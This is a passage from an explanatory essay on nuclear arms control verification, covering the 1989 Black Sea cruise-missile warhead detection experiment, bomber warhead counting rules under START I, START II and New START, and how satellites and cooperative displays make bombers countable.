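Sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), which fly like small pilotless aircraft, had almost none of the features that these rules relied on. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) explain in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that navies could put long-range SLCMs on almost any kind of ship, and that their manufacture and testing were hard to monitor. Nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical, so someone who found one might not know whether a nuclear limit applied to it.

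The Soviet Union wanted START to limit nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs). It argued that unrestricted growth in SLCMs could make limits on other weapons meaningless, and that both sides could adequately verify SLCM limits. The United States said that SLCMs were not strategic weapons and that no one could verify limits on them. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) point out in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the United States had other reasons to resist, since it was ahead in deploying these missiles and felt no urgency about an agreement.

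The US Navy had its own objections to Soviet inspectors aboard its ships. Nuclear weapons were politically sensitive in many of the foreign ports its ships visited, so the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any ship carried them. An inspection might have revealed whether one did. Officials also feared that inspectors would learn details of American warhead design, according to Cochran (1989) in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*.

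At a summit in December 1987, the United States had reluctantly agreed to joint experiments on verifying SLCM limits but, by Cochran's account, then did nothing about them. Cochran was not a neutral source, because he led the American team in the experiment that a private group arranged instead.

### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989 Soviet and American scientists tried to detect a nuclear warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, had arranged the test with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise radiation detector near one of its warheads.

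The *Slava* had launch tubes for sixteen cruise missiles. The Soviet navy removed all but one of the missiles and told the scientists which tube held it. The scientists used seven types of detector, six for gamma rays and one for neutrons.

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector that measures energy finely enough can identify the material as well as register radiation. The Americans put a germanium detector of this kind directly on the launch tube, about 73 centimetres from the middle of the warhead. In 24 minutes of measurements it picked up an average of 393 gamma rays a second, compared with 36 on the empty tube alongside and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The energies matched those of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons.

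The detector had to be close to the warhead. Fetter and colleagues calculated that it could have identified the two materials in ten minutes from about 4 metres above. Looking just for a raised count would have worked at only 2 to 5 metres. The natural background varied by about a factor of two around the ship, and a bigger detector or a longer measurement would not have solved that problem.

Soviet scientists from the Kurchatov Institute worked from much further away. They flew helicopters carrying 2.5 square metres of neutron detectors past the ship to pick up neutrons from the plutonium-240 in weapons plutonium. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, divided the ship into ten zones and set a threshold for each that ordinary fluctuations would rarely cross. On a pass at about 30 metres, the warhead's zone gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against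 a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it gave 2.9, against a threshold of 2.7. The closer pass also produced a borderline reading at one end of the ship, in a zone with no declared warhead.

Another Soviet team, using gamma-ray counters on a landing ship, passed alongside the *Slava* and failed to detect the warhead at all.

Belyaev and colleagues added that the helicopter system had found nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. They named four ships, including the aircraft carrier *America*. If they were right, the Navy's policy of silence concealed less than the Navy thought.

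The *Slava* was an easy case because its launchers stood unshielded above the deck and the scientists knew where to point their instruments. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) had estimated in *Detecting nuclear warheads* that detectors could find ordinary warheads at tens of metres, but only without shielding. But the *Slava*'s launch tubes had 12 centimetres of space above the missile, enough for a tungsten layer that would have hidden the gamma rays. Inspectors might have noticed the tungsten by looking inside or by testing whether gamma rays could pass through the tube. X-rays could also reveal either a warhead or its shielding, but would make the inspection more intrusive.

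A crew could also try to move the weapon. Moving a whole missile at sea looked difficult, and on the *Slava* it would probably have taken a crane on another ship. In theory, sailors could remove just the warhead, hide it in a shielded box during the inspection and put it back later. The simplest way to cheat was to keep the warheads on land, where no detector on a ship could find them, until a crisis.

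Cochran accepted most of this and proposed combining several methods. Inspectors would check missiles for nuclear warheads at gates on shore, then put tags and seals on the canisters and launchers so that nobody could swap a conventional missile for a nuclear one at sea. They would also make surprise inspections with radiation detectors. Like START's treatment of mobile ICBMs, the plan used a checkpoint and a way to identify each missile. But it would have required access to warships and naval depots, and the US Navy refused to give that access.

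He also argued that a ban on nuclear SLCMs would be far easier to verify than a limit, because any that inspectors found would be a violation. That seems right, but a ban would not help inspectors find the missiles.

The worry about design secrets was partly justified. The American readings revealed no sensitive details of the warhead, but they did show that the Soviet Union had put uranium recycled from reactors into its weapons. Cochran thought that several readings a few centimetres apart might have shown whether the warhead had two stages. As a remedy, he suggested a detector that reports only whether a few chosen gamma-ray energies are present, but the experiment did not test one.

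People still refer to the test. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) uses it to explain how someone might detect a warhead inside a satellite.

### A ceiling of 880

In September 1989 the two governments agreed to set SLCMs aside so that the START talks could continue. When they signed the treaty in July 1991, they exchanged identical declarations on SLCMs, separate from the treaty. Each government promised to state every year the maximum number of nuclear SLCMs it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and never to deploy more than 880. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, an official US commentary, shows how little this restricted. The promises were political, with no force in international law. They covered only nuclear missiles with a range above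 600 km deployed aboard ships and submarines, so either side could store as many as it liked on land. The ceiling was higher than any stock the United States had or planned.

The declarations did not allow either side to inspect anything. They allowed for verification if someone found an effective method, but according to the commentary, nobody had, and the two governments were not discussing it.

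| | ICBM in a silo | Mobile ICBM | Nuclear SLCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | A known hole in the ground | A 5 sq km home area, or anywhere in up to 125,000 sq km around it | Many kinds of ship, or a store on land |
| When the count starts | During construction, in view of satellites | When the missile leaves the factory | No agreed point |
| How to tell one from another | Its position | Its serial number | No agreed method; nuclear and conventional versions may look identical |
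| Extra checks needed | Few beyond checking warheads | Factory monitors, movement rules, recounts after exercises | Access to ships and depots, radiation detectors, tags and seals |
| Limit in 1991 | START's overall totals | The same totals, plus a cap of 1,100 warheads | A political promise of at most 880 deployed |

Within ten weeks of signing, both governments went much further without negotiating any verification. President Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would take all its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles off ships and submarines, and Gorbachev announced a similar withdrawal of Soviet naval tactical nuclear weapons in October. American officials expected both countries' yearly declarations to fall to zero, but the declarations did not include the number of missiles stored on land.

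## Setting the counting rule for bombers

The cruise missiles on a bomber are as hard to count as those on a ship. Analysts can use satellite images to count the bombers at an air base but not their weapons, which are normally kept in guarded bunkers at the base or in a depot far away. Inspectors who looked inside a bomber on an ordinary day would find no nuclear weapons, but ground crews could load them later.

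A treaty that limits warheads needs a rule for how many warheads each bomber counts as. The rule could use the number on board, the number the bomber is equipped to carry, or a number that negotiators simply pick. One American B-52H could count as zero, one, ten or twenty warheads, and negotiators chose each of the last three at some point between 1991 and 2010.

### START I: ten, eight or one

In START I a "warhead" was a unit of account and not a physical object, as the official US commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists points out. How many of these units a bomber received depended mainly on whether it was equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), meaning those that fly more than 600 km. Article III, in the U.S. Department of State's text of the treaty, contains the counting rules, and Article V caps the equipment:

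| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Each bomber equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs | 10 warheads, for up to 150 aircraft | 8 warheads, for up to 180 aircraft |
| Each such bomber beyond that total | The number of ALCMs for which it is equipped | The number of ALCMs for which it is equipped |
| Each other nuclear bomber | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |
| Most long-range nuclear ALCMs for which any bomber may be equipped | 20 | 16 |

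The Soviet figure was lower because Soviet bombers carried fewer cruise missiles. The stricter rule for aircraft above the thresholds was a compromise. Moscow had complained that a flat count of ten per aircraft understated what American bombers could carry, so the discount applied only to the first 150.

For bombers above the threshold, "equipped" meant the largest number of ALCMs that any bomber of the same type and variant was equipped to carry. Some B-52Hs had fittings for 12 missiles and others for 20, so every B-52H above the threshold would count as 20 unless the United States declared the two versions as separate variants. An older B-52G would count as 12. The owner chose which aircraft to list as the excess and had to give their number, type, variant and bases. It therefore had reason to put its 20-missile aircraft among the discounted 150 and list the 12-missile ones as the excess.

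START I did not count the air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) themselves. A bomber entered the count when its finished airframe first left the assembly building and satellites could see it, but an ALCM had no equivalent moment.

Counting aircraft works only if the weapons cannot go on something else, and START had several other rules to prevent evasion. Neither side could put two or more nuclear weapons in one long-range ALCM, because that would have made a limit of twenty missiles meaningless. They also could not test or deploy these missiles on an aircraft that was not originally built as a bomber, which ruled out converted airliners and transports.

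Satellites could also help to apply a size test. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, an undeclared bomber type with a planform area (roughly, the area of its outline seen from above) of more than 310 square metres counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner satisfied the other side that it had neither the range nor the cruise missiles of one.

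Test bombers, training bombers and older bombers equipped only for conventional weapons were exempt from the warhead count. The treaty allowed at most 20 test bombers. It also set a combined limit of 75 on training bombers, conventional bombers and former bombers that now served as tankers, reconnaissance aircraft or jammers. Without those caps, either country could have kept a large reserve of uncounted aircraft. The two governments separately agreed to leave 37 Soviet naval Tu-95s outside the treaty. Moscow had given assurances that these aircraft were equipped only for maritime operations, and exhibitions would verify this.

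### One aircraft can change the count for its whole type

A satellite image of a B-52 may not show whether the bomber is equipped for ALCMs. START I therefore used a type rule. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, every bomber of that type counted as equipped for them. The only exceptions were bombers that were not equipped for them and could be distinguished from those that were. The difference had to be visible to satellites or, if satellite images left doubt, to inspectors.

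Suppose a country has 100 bombers of one type and has equipped 40 of them for ALCMs. If all 100 look alike, they count as 1,000 warheads, at ten each. If the other 60 are distinguishable, the total falls to 460, because 40 aircraft count as ten each and 60 count as one each. Making the difference easy to see therefore gives the owner room for 540 more warheads under the ceiling. The rule is clever because it counts any ambiguity against the owner, so the other side doesn't have to prove anything.

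The rule also treated a bomber type as not equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs if nobody had flight-tested one from any bomber of that type. The American B-2 stealth bomber met this condition, so each B-2 counted as one warhead. The B-1 did not, because test aircraft had flown with ALCMs. The two sides added a legally binding letter with detailed provisions to give Moscow confidence that the B-1 was not equipped for these missiles.

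Conventional cruise missiles raised the same difficulty, and the negotiators settled it with a cutoff date. Any type of long-range ALCM first flight-tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, whatever warhead it carried. A type first tested later could be exempt if it was conventional and distinguishable from the nuclear ones. The cutoff was crude, but a test date is much easier to establish than the contents of a warhead.

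### How much START I left out

The gap between the count and the possible load is simple to work out:

- **United States:** 150 aircraft × 10 = 1,500 counted warheads. At 20 missiles each, the same aircraft could be equipped for 3,000.
- **Soviet Union:** 180 aircraft × 8 = 1,440 counted warheads. At 16 missiles each, they could be equipped for 2,880.

So as many as 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet warheads could go uncounted. The US commentary called these figures roughly comparable, and the thresholds of 150 and 180 seem to have balanced the sides fairly well on paper.

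The size of the discount depended on the fleet. Under START I, a B-52G with 12 missiles counted as ten, while one version of the Soviet Tu-95, equipped for only six, counted as eight. The largest discount went to bombers without long-range ALCMs. Each counted as one weapon, though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service. A hundred such aircraft could carry at least 1,500 weapons that the official comparison of the two sides left out.

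The United States also relied more on bombers than the Soviet Union did. Under START's rules, it had 10,563 warheads in September 1990, of which 8,210 were on ballistic missiles, leaving 2,353 for bombers, or 22% of the total. The same subtraction gives 855 for the Soviet Union, or 8%. At eight warheads each, that is at most 106 ALCM bombers, well short of the 180 that qualified for the discount. The rule was therefore worth more to the United States despite looking even-handed, because the United States already had a large bomber force.

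START I encouraged both countries to rely on bombers in another way. It capped ballistic missile warheads at 4,900, so only bombers could use the remaining 1,100 under the overall limit of 6,000. The United States could fill that remainder with 110 ALCM bombers, which could be equipped for 2,200 cruise missiles.

### START II: counting what the aircraft is equipped for

START II dropped the discount. Every nuclear weapon for which a bomber was equipped would count as one warhead, whether it was a long-range cruise missile, a short-range missile or a bomb. The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993) describes this as "a significant departure" from START I.

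The treaty listed a number of warheads for each type of bomber. A B-52H would count as 20, a B-52G as 12, and a B-1B or B-2 as 16. The B-2 had previously counted as one. Russia's Tu-160 would count as 12, and the two cruise-missile versions of the Tu-95 as 16 and six.

Agreeing on what "equipped" meant was among the hardest parts of the negotiation. The Russian delegation wanted to count attachment points, the devices that hold weapons to the aircraft or its weapon racks, and work out the most weapons that could physically fit. The Americans objected that this would greatly overstate what their bombers could realistically carry on a long mission. They proposed counting the largest load that any bomber of the type or variant would have when deployed.

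The American approach prevailed. In December 1992 Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger wrote to the Russian foreign minister that the United States had an "absolute legal and political requirement" to stay within the listed numbers. The letter created no new obligation, but Russia accepted it and stopped asking the Americans to remove spare attachment points. Each country would exhibit one bomber of each type and variant to demonstrate its load and give 90 days' notice before changing a listed number.

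Under START II, a bomber's warhead count would therefore have matched its declared load, but some aircraft would still have had fittings for more weapons. The treaty would also have let each side assign up to 100 bombers to conventional missions without altering their ability to carry nuclear weapons. These bombers would not have counted toward its warhead limit, although each still counted as one warhead under START I. The United States intended to use this exemption for its B-1s.

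START II never entered into force, so its counting rule was never tested. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no counting rule. The United States counted weapons loaded on bombers or stored at their bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. According to Woolf, the American total omitted warheads that could go on systems in overhaul or with conventional missions.

Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years. Under the American method, this lowered the count without destroying any weapons. Counting by location gives an owner a reason to move weapons, and a rule that counts the aircraft avoids this.

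### New START: one bomber, one warhead

New START counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whether it carried bombs or cruise missiles. Bombers in repair or production plants, and up to ten test aircraft, did not count as deployed. They were excluded from the warhead total and the limit of 700, but still counted toward the overall limit of 800.

The US government's official *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives two reasons for the number. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons actually on board, as the treaty did for missiles, would have given zero, even though the bombers could still deliver weapons stored on or near their bases. The number could be so low, according to the analysis, because bombers "are not fast-flying, first-strike weapons" and therefore make a crisis more stable. A bomber takes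 hours to reach its target, and its government can call it back.

The Congressional Research Service gives a more practical explanation. Inspectors would find no warheads on the bombers they visited, so the parties needed an arbitrary number and chose to count one warhead per bomber.

Kristensen reports, citing US officials, that Washington wanted to count real bomber weapons but that Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), which defends the rule, also says that Russia refused, but does not settle on a reason. Russia may have wanted to keep inspectors away or to continue leaving bomber weapons out of the count, as it had under the Moscow Treaty. Either way, the decision to count each bomber as one weapon resulted partly from a dispute over access.

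The American B-52H force could carry far more warheads than New START counted. In January 2026, days before the treaty expired, the United States had 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, which counted as 46 warheads. According to Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, loading each with 20 cruise missiles would take 920 missiles, or 1,520 if the Air Force returned 30 converted aircraft to nuclear use.

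The maximum also exaggerates the number of weapons. Scappatura and Tanter estimate that about 500 cruise missiles are assigned to the B-52 force, or about 11 for each nuclear-capable aircraft, with some at bomber bases and the rest in central storage. START I's rule would have counted 460 for the same force, which is much closer to the real stock than either 46 or 920. The close match is partly luck, but it shows that a discounted rule can give a reasonable estimate.

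To compare the three treaties, suppose a country has 160 deployed B-52Hs, each equipped for 20 long-range nuclear ALCMs, and 20 deployed B-2s, each equipped for 16 nuclear bombs.

| Aircraft | START I | START II | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 150 B-52Hs | 1,500 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Ten more B-52Hs | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| 20 B-2s | 20 | 320 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,720** | **3,520** | **180** |
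| Treaty's ceiling for all warheads | 6,000 | 3,500 | 1,550 |
| Share of the ceiling used | 29% | 101% | 12% |

These bombers alone would exceed START II's warhead limit, but under New START the country could still have 1,370 warheads on its missiles.

### The dispute over discounting

Kristensen supported New START but called its treatment of bombers a "fake" counting rule. He estimated that the United States then had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600. New START's rule would count the same forces as 1,650 and 1,740. It would leave out about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones, or about a third of Russia's total. Together, the uncounted warheads outnumbered the combined arsenals of Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan.

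This undermined the White House's claim that the new ceiling was 30% below the old one. The ceiling was lower, but the two treaties counted different things.

Christopher Ford, an American arms control analyst, made a similar calculation in *The "New START" Agreement* (2010). The United States then had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s and 16 nuclear-capable B-2s, he wrote, which would count as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136. He added one warhead for each of the 786 American missiles and reached 1,922, well above the ceiling of 1,550. His example uses 846 missiles and bombers, more than the 700 that New START allowed. But a force within the treaty's limits could have had even more warheads. With 60 bombers counted as 60 warheads, the United States could put 1,490 warheads on its missiles, for a possible total of 2,626.

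Ford was not much troubled by this, since he thought both countries could load their bombers heavily and "the sky wouldn't fall". He objected instead to how the White House had presented the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation went further and argued that a count of one was, in a sense, too high, since the bombers had nothing on board. It also said that the United States could still count Russian bombers by satellite and had learned a good deal about what they could carry from fifteen years of START I.

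The Center also quoted Steven Pifer, an arms control specialist, who noted that favourable treatment for bombers had been central to American arms control policy for some 40 years. Pifer is right about the precedent, but New START made the discount much larger. START I counted an ALCM bomber at half its maximum load or more, while New START counted a fully equipped B-52H at a twentieth of its load.

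It is less clear which country gained more from the rule. The Center thought any advantage went to the United States because it had more nuclear-capable bombers. But Ford gives figures of 60 nuclear-capable American bombers and 79 Russian heavy bombers in 2008, and Kristensen estimates that the rule leaves almost twice as many Russian weapons uncounted as American ones. The answer depends on whether one compares aircraft, maximum loads or the weapons assigned to the aircraft.

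Simplicity is a good reason to count a fixed number of warheads per bomber. Each side only has to count aircraft, which satellites do well, and nobody has to enter a bunker. But ten would have been just as easy to verify as one, so simplicity doesn't justify choosing one. Kristensen asked why, if the number had to be arbitrary, the negotiators had not chosen ten, as in START I, or 12, which he gave as the medium load of American and Russian bombers.

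The case for such a low number therefore rests on stability, but critics have a strong reply. New START had no separate ceiling for missile warheads, so each side could use the room saved by the bomber rule for missiles, which are faster and, on the stability argument, more dangerous. If each of the 60 American bombers had counted as ten warheads, they would have used 600 of the 1,550 allowed and left 950 for missiles instead of 1,490. START I also favoured bombers, but its ceiling of 4,900 missile warheads prevented either side from using all the savings on missiles.

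The comparison probably overstates the effect, because negotiators settle the ceiling and the counting rule together. If each bomber had counted as ten, both governments would probably have asked for a ceiling well above 1,550. That ceiling would have looked less impressive, but it would have been closer to the number of weapons each country could use.

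## Making bombers visible to satellites

A rule that counts bombers works only if the other side can see them and tell one kind from another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Russia relied on satellites and other national technical means for most of their evidence, even with data exchanges and inspections. Satellites can easily photograph a bomber parked in the open, but verification is harder when the bomber is under a roof or looks the same from above as one in a different treaty category.

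### Marking the cruise-missile bombers

SALT II, signed in 1979, distinguished heavy bombers from similar aircraft by requiring differences that satellites could see. Its Fourth Agreed Statement, which the National Academies reprint, exempted an aircraft of a heavy bomber type if it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The difference had to affect what the aircraft could do, so removing the bomb bay might qualify but repainting the aircraft would not.

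A similar rule covered bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km, but bombers already in service only had to look different on the outside.

The rule mattered because SALT II put a combined limit of 1,320 on cruise-missile bombers and launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. In November 1978 the United States had 1,046 of those launchers and 574 heavy bombers, none yet equipped for long-range cruise missiles. It therefore had room for 274 cruise-missile bombers. If the Soviet Union had been allowed to count all 574 as cruise-missile bombers, the United States would have been 300 over the limit.

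From 1982 the US Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with ALCMs, six under each wing. It also gave these aircraft "strakelets", small fairings where the front edge of the wing meets the fuselage, according to AirVectors, an aviation history website. The fairings were meant to help Soviet analysts recognise the aircraft. They were a better marker than the missile pylons, which are under the wing and removable.

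The fairings were still a fairly weak safeguard. They marked the bombers equipped for cruise missiles, so an air force that wanted to cheat could have equipped a B-52G for the missiles and left the fairings off. A functional difference is harder to fake because the other bombers are physically unable to carry the missiles.

SALT II never entered into force, but both countries observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States therefore altered almost a hundred aircraft to comply with it.

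START I extended the principle to five categories, which had to be distinguishable from one another within a single type: bombers with long-range nuclear ALCMs, bombers with other nuclear weapons, conventional bombers, training bombers and former bombers. The B-52G appears in the treaty's official photographs, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, both among the ALCM bombers and among the other nuclear bombers.

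### Sorting bombers by base

START I also made a bomber's location evidence of its category. The shared database assigned bombers to named air bases, and the treaty restricted what each base could hold, in the text published by the U.S. State Department:

- Neither side could base ALCM bombers, other nuclear bombers and conventional bombers together. Each of these categories needed its own air bases.
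- Test bombers could be based only at flight test centres and bomber factories, and training bombers only at training facilities.
- Neither side could keep long-range nuclear ALCMs at bases for any other category of bomber, or at training facilities.
- Storage areas for these missiles had to be at least 100 km from bases for other nuclear bombers, conventional bomber bases and training facilities. Storage areas for any bomber's nuclear weapons had to be at least 100 km from the last two.

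These rules reduced how much an analyst had to infer from a single photograph. A bomber with the features of the ALCM version did not belong at a base declared for conventional bombers, whatever it was carrying, and neither did a nuclear weapons store. Satellite images don't show what is inside a bunker, but analysts can often recognise a nuclear weapons store from the outside. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) lists the signs, which include several rings of fencing, sheltered loading areas and a layout like that of known nuclear sites.

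The 100 km rule would have caused little delay in a crisis, since a truck can cover the distance in a couple of hours, but it was more useful in peacetime. A country that wanted to practise loading ALCMs onto bombers not allowed to carry them would have had to send guarded convoys along public roads or build a secret store near the base.

### The exception for shelters

The satellites used for monitoring also needed legal protection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was the first to formally ban interference with them (Gleason 2020), and later treaties repeated the ban. The official US analysis of New START gives destroying, blinding and jamming a satellite as examples of interference. The treaties never listed the systems they protected. According to Morić and Korda, this kept intelligence methods secret and left each side slightly unsure of what the other could see.

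Article IX of START I banned concealment, with two exceptions. One covered ICBM bases and the areas where mobile missiles operated. It did not mention air bases, so a camouflage net over a row of bombers would probably have broken the rule. The other permitted "environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms", and applied to bombers as well as missiles.

START made an exception for shelters because ground crews need to work on aircraft out of the snow and the B-2's radar-absorbing skin needs protection from the weather. New START has the same exception, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a ban on shelters would have disrupted normal operations.

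A hangar hides a bomber from satellites whether or not it was built for that purpose. START I limited shelters for road-mobile missiles, but its articles set no such limit on hangars at air bases. Under those articles alone, a country with enough hangars could have kept every bomber indoors for most of the year. This weakens the claim that arms control forced Russia to keep its bombers in the open, where Ukrainian drones hit them in 2025.

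### Six hours in the open

START I made up for the shelter exception with the cooperative measures in Article XII. Either side could name one of the other's air bases, and the other then had to bring the bombers there outside.

| Hours after the request | What happened at the base |
|---|---|
| 0 | The requesting side named one air base |
| By 12 | The owner listed any bombers that it could not readily move because of maintenance or operations, and had all the others at the base in the open |
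| 12 to 18 | The bombers stayed outside, with no concealment |
| 18 | The owner could put them back under cover |

The display included former bombers, such as those converted into tankers. Each aircraft had to come completely out of its hangar. The owner could cancel if events beyond its control made the display impossible, but the other side's request then did not count as used.

The requesting side knew its satellites' orbits, so it could time its request to suit them. If it made the request at 8 p.m. local time, the bombers would be outside from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. the next day. Article XII did not provide for a repeat if cloud covered the base, which was a serious drawback for satellites with cameras but not for those with radar.

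Suppose the database lists 20 bombers at the base and the owner reports that two are in pieces for maintenance. Satellite images should then show no more than 18. If they show 15, the other three may be flying or visiting another base. If they show 19, the owner has to explain the extra one, which may be visiting from another base.

The procedure had some fairly large gaps. Twelve hours is enough time to fly an illegal bomber to another airfield. Article XII also did not limit how many aircraft an owner could report as immovable. Most surprisingly, it did not require the owner of a bomber base to open its hangars, although a side displaying its road-mobile missiles had to open the roofs of their shelters so that satellites could see whether anything was still inside. A display could therefore confirm that the declared bombers existed, but the owner could have left an extra one indoors.

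Inspectors could not check the hangars during the display either, because neither side could request a display and an inspection at the same base at the same time. They could come once the display was over, so a side that hid a bomber still risked being caught.

Each side could request up to seven displays a year of bombers, road-mobile missiles and missile trains combined, with no more than two at any one air base. Bombers were probably the best use of a request, since one display covered every movable bomber at a base, while a display of road-mobile missiles could cover at most 10% of the other side's deployed launchers.

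The period between the twelfth and eighteenth hours is the only one in which the treaty guaranteed a view. This gives:

- **One air base:** 2 displays × 6 hours = 12 hours a year, or about 0.14% of the year.
- **All seven requests:** 7 displays × 6 hours = 42 hours a year, if the requesting side spent none of them on missiles.

The treaty allowed extra requests after periods when bombers were harder to follow. Each side could hold one major bomber exercise a year, lasting up to 30 days. The other side could not inspect the air bases involved until three days after the exercise ended, but could then request an additional display at one of them within 30 days. That could bring the guaranteed total at one base to 18 hours. After an operational dispersal, when a government sent out its forces in a crisis, the other side could make up to two additional requests, for bombers or mobile missiles.

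The twelve hours of display each year were a minimum. Bombers often stood outside anyway, where satellites could photograph them whenever they passed overhead. The displays mattered most for aircraft that the owner normally kept indoors. They also made cheating more awkward, because the owner of an illegal bomber had to be ready all year to hide it at half a day's notice.

### What New START kept

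Article X of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, repeats the bans on interference and concealment almost word for word, along with the exception for shelters. The two governments seem to have dropped the displays. None of the treaty's articles resembles START I's Article XII. The official US analysis lists the headings of the Protocol's ten parts and three annexes, and no heading mentions displays of working bombers. Morić and Korda's summary of the verification measures mentions satellites, data exchanges, notifications and inspections, but no displays on request. The treaty did require an owner to leave a destroyed bomber in view for at least 60 days.

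Dropping the displays would fit the treaty's stated aim of a simpler and cheaper system, and it was reasonable while inspectors could visit air bases. But once inspections stopped in 2020, neither side had an agreed way to have the other bring its bombers out of their hangars.

New START also relaxed the rules on basing. It required only that nuclear and conventional bombers be kept at separate bases, unless the parties agreed otherwise. They agreed to an exception in the treaty's Third Agreed Statement, which allowed nuclear and converted bombers of the same type to share a base. During the negotiations, the United States told Russia that it planned to base its B-52Hs this way.

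When nuclear and conventional bombers share a base, analysts can no longer tell them apart by location, so the aircraft have to look different. Nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a fin on each side of the fuselage that the converted ones lack. Morić and Korda estimate that each fin is about 30 centimetres long. The best ordinary commercial images have a resolution of 30 centimetres, meaning each pixel covers a square of ground that wide, so the fin would be about one pixel long. An analyst who couldn't make out the fins might count all 76 B-52Hs correctly without knowing which 46 were nuclear-capable.

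The treaty allowed differences this small because they only had to be visible to satellites or inspectors, an approach that is less effective without inspectors.

### Counting by satellite alone

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose to replace inspectors with "Cooperative Technical Means". National technical means depend mainly on the other side not interfering, but under this approach each government would help the other's satellites see its weapons, as START I's displays did. The two governments would keep New START's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, and set up a commission to settle disputes. The agreement could be a treaty or an informal arrangement.

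The system would first look for bombers with synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites, which build images from the echoes of microwave pulses and so work at night and through cloud. *The Cipher Brief* notes that armed forces used to move during bad weather to avoid optical satellites. Software would find, classify and count the aircraft in each radar image. When the sky was clear, it would direct an optical satellite to take a sharper picture.

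Morić and Korda also want each bomber to have a code on its wings or fuselage, large enough to read from space. American bombers already carry individual numbers, but on the tail or the nose gear door, where they are hard to read in satellite images. The code would give the bomber's type, home base and history, and analysts would check it against a confidential shared database.

Unlike a silo, a bomber can move from one base to another between two satellite passes, so analysts might count it twice or not at all. Codes would let them combine images from different days and still know which aircraft they had seen, so they wouldn't need images of every base at nearly the same time. If one code appeared at two distant bases within minutes, it would show that the owner was using it on two bombers.

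**What satellites can distinguish.** An American government note from 1996, which Morić and Korda reproduce, estimates the resolution needed for each task. For aircraft, the figures are:

| Task | Resolution needed |
|---|---|
| Detecting that an aircraft is there | 4.5 m |
| Identifying its general type | 1.5 m |
| Identifying it precisely | 1 m |
| Describing its dimensions and equipment | 15 cm |
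| Detailed technical analysis | 4.5 cm |

Commercial images at 30 centimetres are therefore sharp enough to count bombers in the open and identify their type. A B-1B would be about 150 pixels long. Small fittings are harder to see, but government satellites have finer resolution. In 2019 President Trump posted a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts worked out from it that American satellites could achieve a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. At that resolution, the B-52H's fin would be three pixels long, and a low sun might make its shadow easier to see than the fin itself.

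Commercial satellites have a different advantage, which is that governments can publish their images freely. A government that accuses another of cheating may not want to publish images from its own satellites, because they would reveal how well its cameras work. Outside analysts can also use commercial images to make their own discoveries. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that researchers using open sources discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Silo fields are relatively easy to find, though, because they take many months to dig and cannot be moved indoors when a satellite approaches.

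The main benefit of automation is that analysts can watch many bases often. ICEYE, a company that sells radar images, has 54 satellites in orbit, according to *SpaceWar*, and no team of people could count the aircraft in every image from a fleet that size. Morić and Korda demonstrate automated analysis with software that picked out and classified aeroplanes and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. By comparing images from different passes, the software could also help show which aircraft had moved.

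Automated counts would still need human checks. Suppose software classifies each aircraft correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 60 bombers in a fleet right is 0.99^60, or about 55%. Nearly half of its counts would contain at least one mistake, and a government could not accuse its rival of cheating each time. Repeated images would correct random errors, but they would not help if the software always mistook the same transport aircraft for a bomber, or if the country that owns the bombers had found a way to fool it.

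Morić and Korda expect their system to be less likely than inspections to detect cheating at first, but to improve as analysts learn each base's routine. They also argue that, with full cooperation, it could give both sides as much transparency as New START did. This is plausible for bombers, since New START counted the aircraft regardless of what they carried. It is less plausible for missiles, because their count depended on warheads that inspectors had to see up close.

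### Loads, stores and closed hangars

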